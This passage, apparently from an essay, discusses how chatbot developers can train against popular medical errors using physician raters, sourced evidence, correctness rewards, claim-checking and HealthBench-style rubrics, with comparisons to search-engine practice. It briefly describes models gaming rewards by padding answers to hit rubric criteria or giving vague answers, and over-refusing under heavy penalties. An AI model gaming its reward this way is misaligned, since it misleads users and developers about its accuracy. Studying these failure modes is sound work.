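A more direct remedy is to hire raters who can recognise the error. They don't all need to be doctors. If 60% of lay raters prefer a popular mistake but only 10% of physicians do, most choices favour the correct answer once physicians make more than a fifth of the comparisons, and training starts to make the mistake rarer.

Physicians should use their time on questions that lay raters are likely to get wrong. They could write down common misconceptions in their field, or review pairs of answers where lay raters disagree with a medical reference. Reviewing only pairs where lay raters disagree with each other would miss the most popular errors, because lay raters mostly agree on those.

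Giving lay raters reliable sources may be a cheaper way to achieve the same thing. If 60% of raters prefer the mistake and a quarter of them change their minds after reading a good source, only 45% still prefer it. In the earlier example, where the base model made the mistake 40% of the time and $\beta = 0.2$, this would reduce the mistake's share after training from 84% to 20%.

The search experiments give some reason to think that sources would help raters, since Pogacar and colleagues' students judged treatments much more accurately when they saw mostly correct results. But extra time barely helped the students in the follow-up experiment, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in confident texts even though they could look up facts. So a developer would probably have to put the relevant evidence next to the answers and pay raters to read it.

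Even experts can't settle every question. When nobody knows the answer, the best response is to say so, and raters need to be able to reward that.

### Checking claims and rewarding right answers

Developers can also reward accuracy directly. For questions with a known answer, a program can give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. This works best for maths problems and programming tasks with automatic tests, but it can also work for a yes-or-no question about a treatment if a Cochrane review supplies the answer. Raters' beliefs then don't affect the score, so a popular error gets no more reward than an obscure one.

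In a small example, Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and the gain of 17 points shows that such a reward can protect accuracy when a user expresses an opinion. It is less clear whether a model trained on a few thousand medical questions would avoid popular errors on other questions. A test would have to leave whole misconceptions out of the training questions, because a model might otherwise do well just by remembering answers it had practised.

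A reward that gives nothing for "I don't know" encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A developer can discourage it by subtracting $w$ points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - w(1-p)$ points on average, which is better than zero only when

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

With $w = 3$, the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A very large penalty would make it refuse many questions it could usefully answer.

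Longer answers contain many claims, some true and some false. A checking program can split an answer into claims, look each up in a trusted source and reward the answer according to the results. The evidence that such training improves accuracy is fairly good. Both *The Dawn After the Dark* and Chaduvula reported fewer factual errors after training on comparisons that favoured the more accurate answer.

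Rewarding correctness can make answers short and vague, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose one answer about colds makes nine true claims and one false one, while another makes only two claims, both true. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, the shorter answer scores 100% and the longer one 90%. If the reward is the number of true claims minus $w$ times the number of false ones, the longer answer scores higher whenever $w$ is less than 7. The developer has to decide how many useful facts make up for one mistake, and a wrong date should count much less than a wrong dose.

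The choice of source matters too. A program that checked claims against ordinary web pages could reward the same errors that search engines return. Medical papers are safer, but Hashavit and colleagues found that they also overstate how well treatments work. Systematic reviews are better because they weigh the quality of trials as well as counting their results.

### Rubrics written by physicians

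Physicians can decide in advance which facts and mistakes matter in a particular answer. For HealthBench, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote criteria for answers in 5,000 realistic health conversations. Meeting a criterion adds points, or subtracts them if the criterion describes something harmful or wrong. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total points divided by the maximum possible.

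A rubric for a question about treating a cold might give 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't work against viruses and 5 for listing the symptoms that need a doctor, and subtract 8 for recommending antibiotics. An answer that gives the explanation but doesn't list the symptoms scores $7/12$, or 58%. One that lists the symptoms but recommends antibiotics scores $(5-8)/12$, or −25%, however friendly or convincing it sounds.

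OpenAI designed HealthBench as a test, but developers can use the same kind of scoring as a reward. This scoring should work particularly well against popular errors, because doctors hear common misconceptions from patients and can list them in advance. It may not penalize an unusual mistake that no physician thought of.

The main danger of training a model on scores like HealthBench's is that it might write long answers that cover every likely criterion. When Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI summaries with HealthBench's criteria, omissions lowered accuracy scores far more than stated errors did, so a model trained on such scores would gain most by adding information. People might overlook the important part of a long answer, much as many participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned.

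A rubric can also deal with questions with no settled answer, such as whether a treatment works when its Cochrane review was inconclusive. A yes-or-no reward can't handle these, but a rubric can give points for saying the evidence is inconclusive and deduct them for promising a cure.

### What search companies did for health queries

Search companies can't write a rubric for every query, so they rely partly on judgements about who published a page. Google says it gives more weight to signs of authority and expertise when a query concerns health. Some of these signs also measure popularity. PageRank, for example, depends on links, and a page that repeats a widely shared misconception can attract many links.

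Google also publishes written standards for the people who rate its search results. It holds pages about health to a higher standard, as part of a category it calls "Your Money or Your Life". Google tells raters to consider the author's experience, expertise and authority and, above all, whether the page is trustworthy. They should give very low ratings to harmful pages that contradict well-established expert consensus. Google says these ratings don't directly set any page's rank but help it judge changes to the search engine. The antitrust court found that they also help train RankEmbed.

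Such standards make the task easier for lay raters. A rater who doesn't know whether antibiotics cure colds can still find out whether a page comes from a national health service and whether medical organisations agree with it. AI developers could give the same instructions to people who compare chatbot answers. But reputation is an imperfect guide, because a respected site can publish a weak study.

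In a patent application filed in January 2015, Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft first proposed comparing the content of pages with authoritative sources. They define truth as information that people can objectively verify or on which authorities agree. They name Cochrane reviews as an authority for medicine and a manufacturer's service manual as one for car repairs. For politics and religion, they accept that truth may depend on the chosen source or not apply at all.

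One version of the proposal uses two rankings, one weighted more towards popularity and the other towards accuracy. The engine could show the lists together, mix them into one, or let the user switch between them. These designs would probably have quite different effects. Someone who already believes in a remedy has little reason to switch from a popular list that supports it, whereas a mixed list would put accurate pages in front of everyone. Pogacar and colleagues' experiment also favours mixing the lists, because the number of correct pages had a clearer effect than their order.

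Another part of the application would let popular beliefs influence the results again. Users could report that the corrected results were biased, and the engine could then show those pages less often. If many people believe in a useless treatment, they may well report the accurate pages.

The patent application proposes these methods without testing whether they improve accuracy, and it doesn't show that Bing adopted them. There is little public evidence about authority signals either. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' results look better than White's from 2013, but the questions were different, and much else about search had changed. To measure the benefit, a search company would have to rank the same health pages with and without its authority signals and have physicians check the top results.

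### When the authorities are wrong

All these methods favour established medical opinion, which has sometimes been badly wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes many of them and that antibiotics can cure those patients. A chatbot trained against an answer key from 1975 would have lost marks for giving the correct explanation. It would also have learned to repeat the mistake in every conversation, whereas training on the ratings of people who disagree leaves some variety in the chatbot's answers.

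But training on approval would hardly have helped, because most patients also believed that stress caused ulcers. The fair comparison is how often each method is wrong, and on medical questions a careful review of trials should be wrong much less often than a vote among people who haven't read them. Medical reviews also include their evidence and date, so a developer can find and change the answers that depend on an outdated review. A rating that records only which answer was preferred doesn't show when it has become outdated.

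Developers can reduce the remaining risk by rewarding answers that describe how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree. They could also ask experts to predict their colleagues' answers, which could reveal when an informed minority's answer is more common than expected. This might have helped in the years after Marshall and Warren published their results, when many doctors still doubted them, but it could have done little earlier, because hardly any doctors had the evidence needed to form an informed minority.
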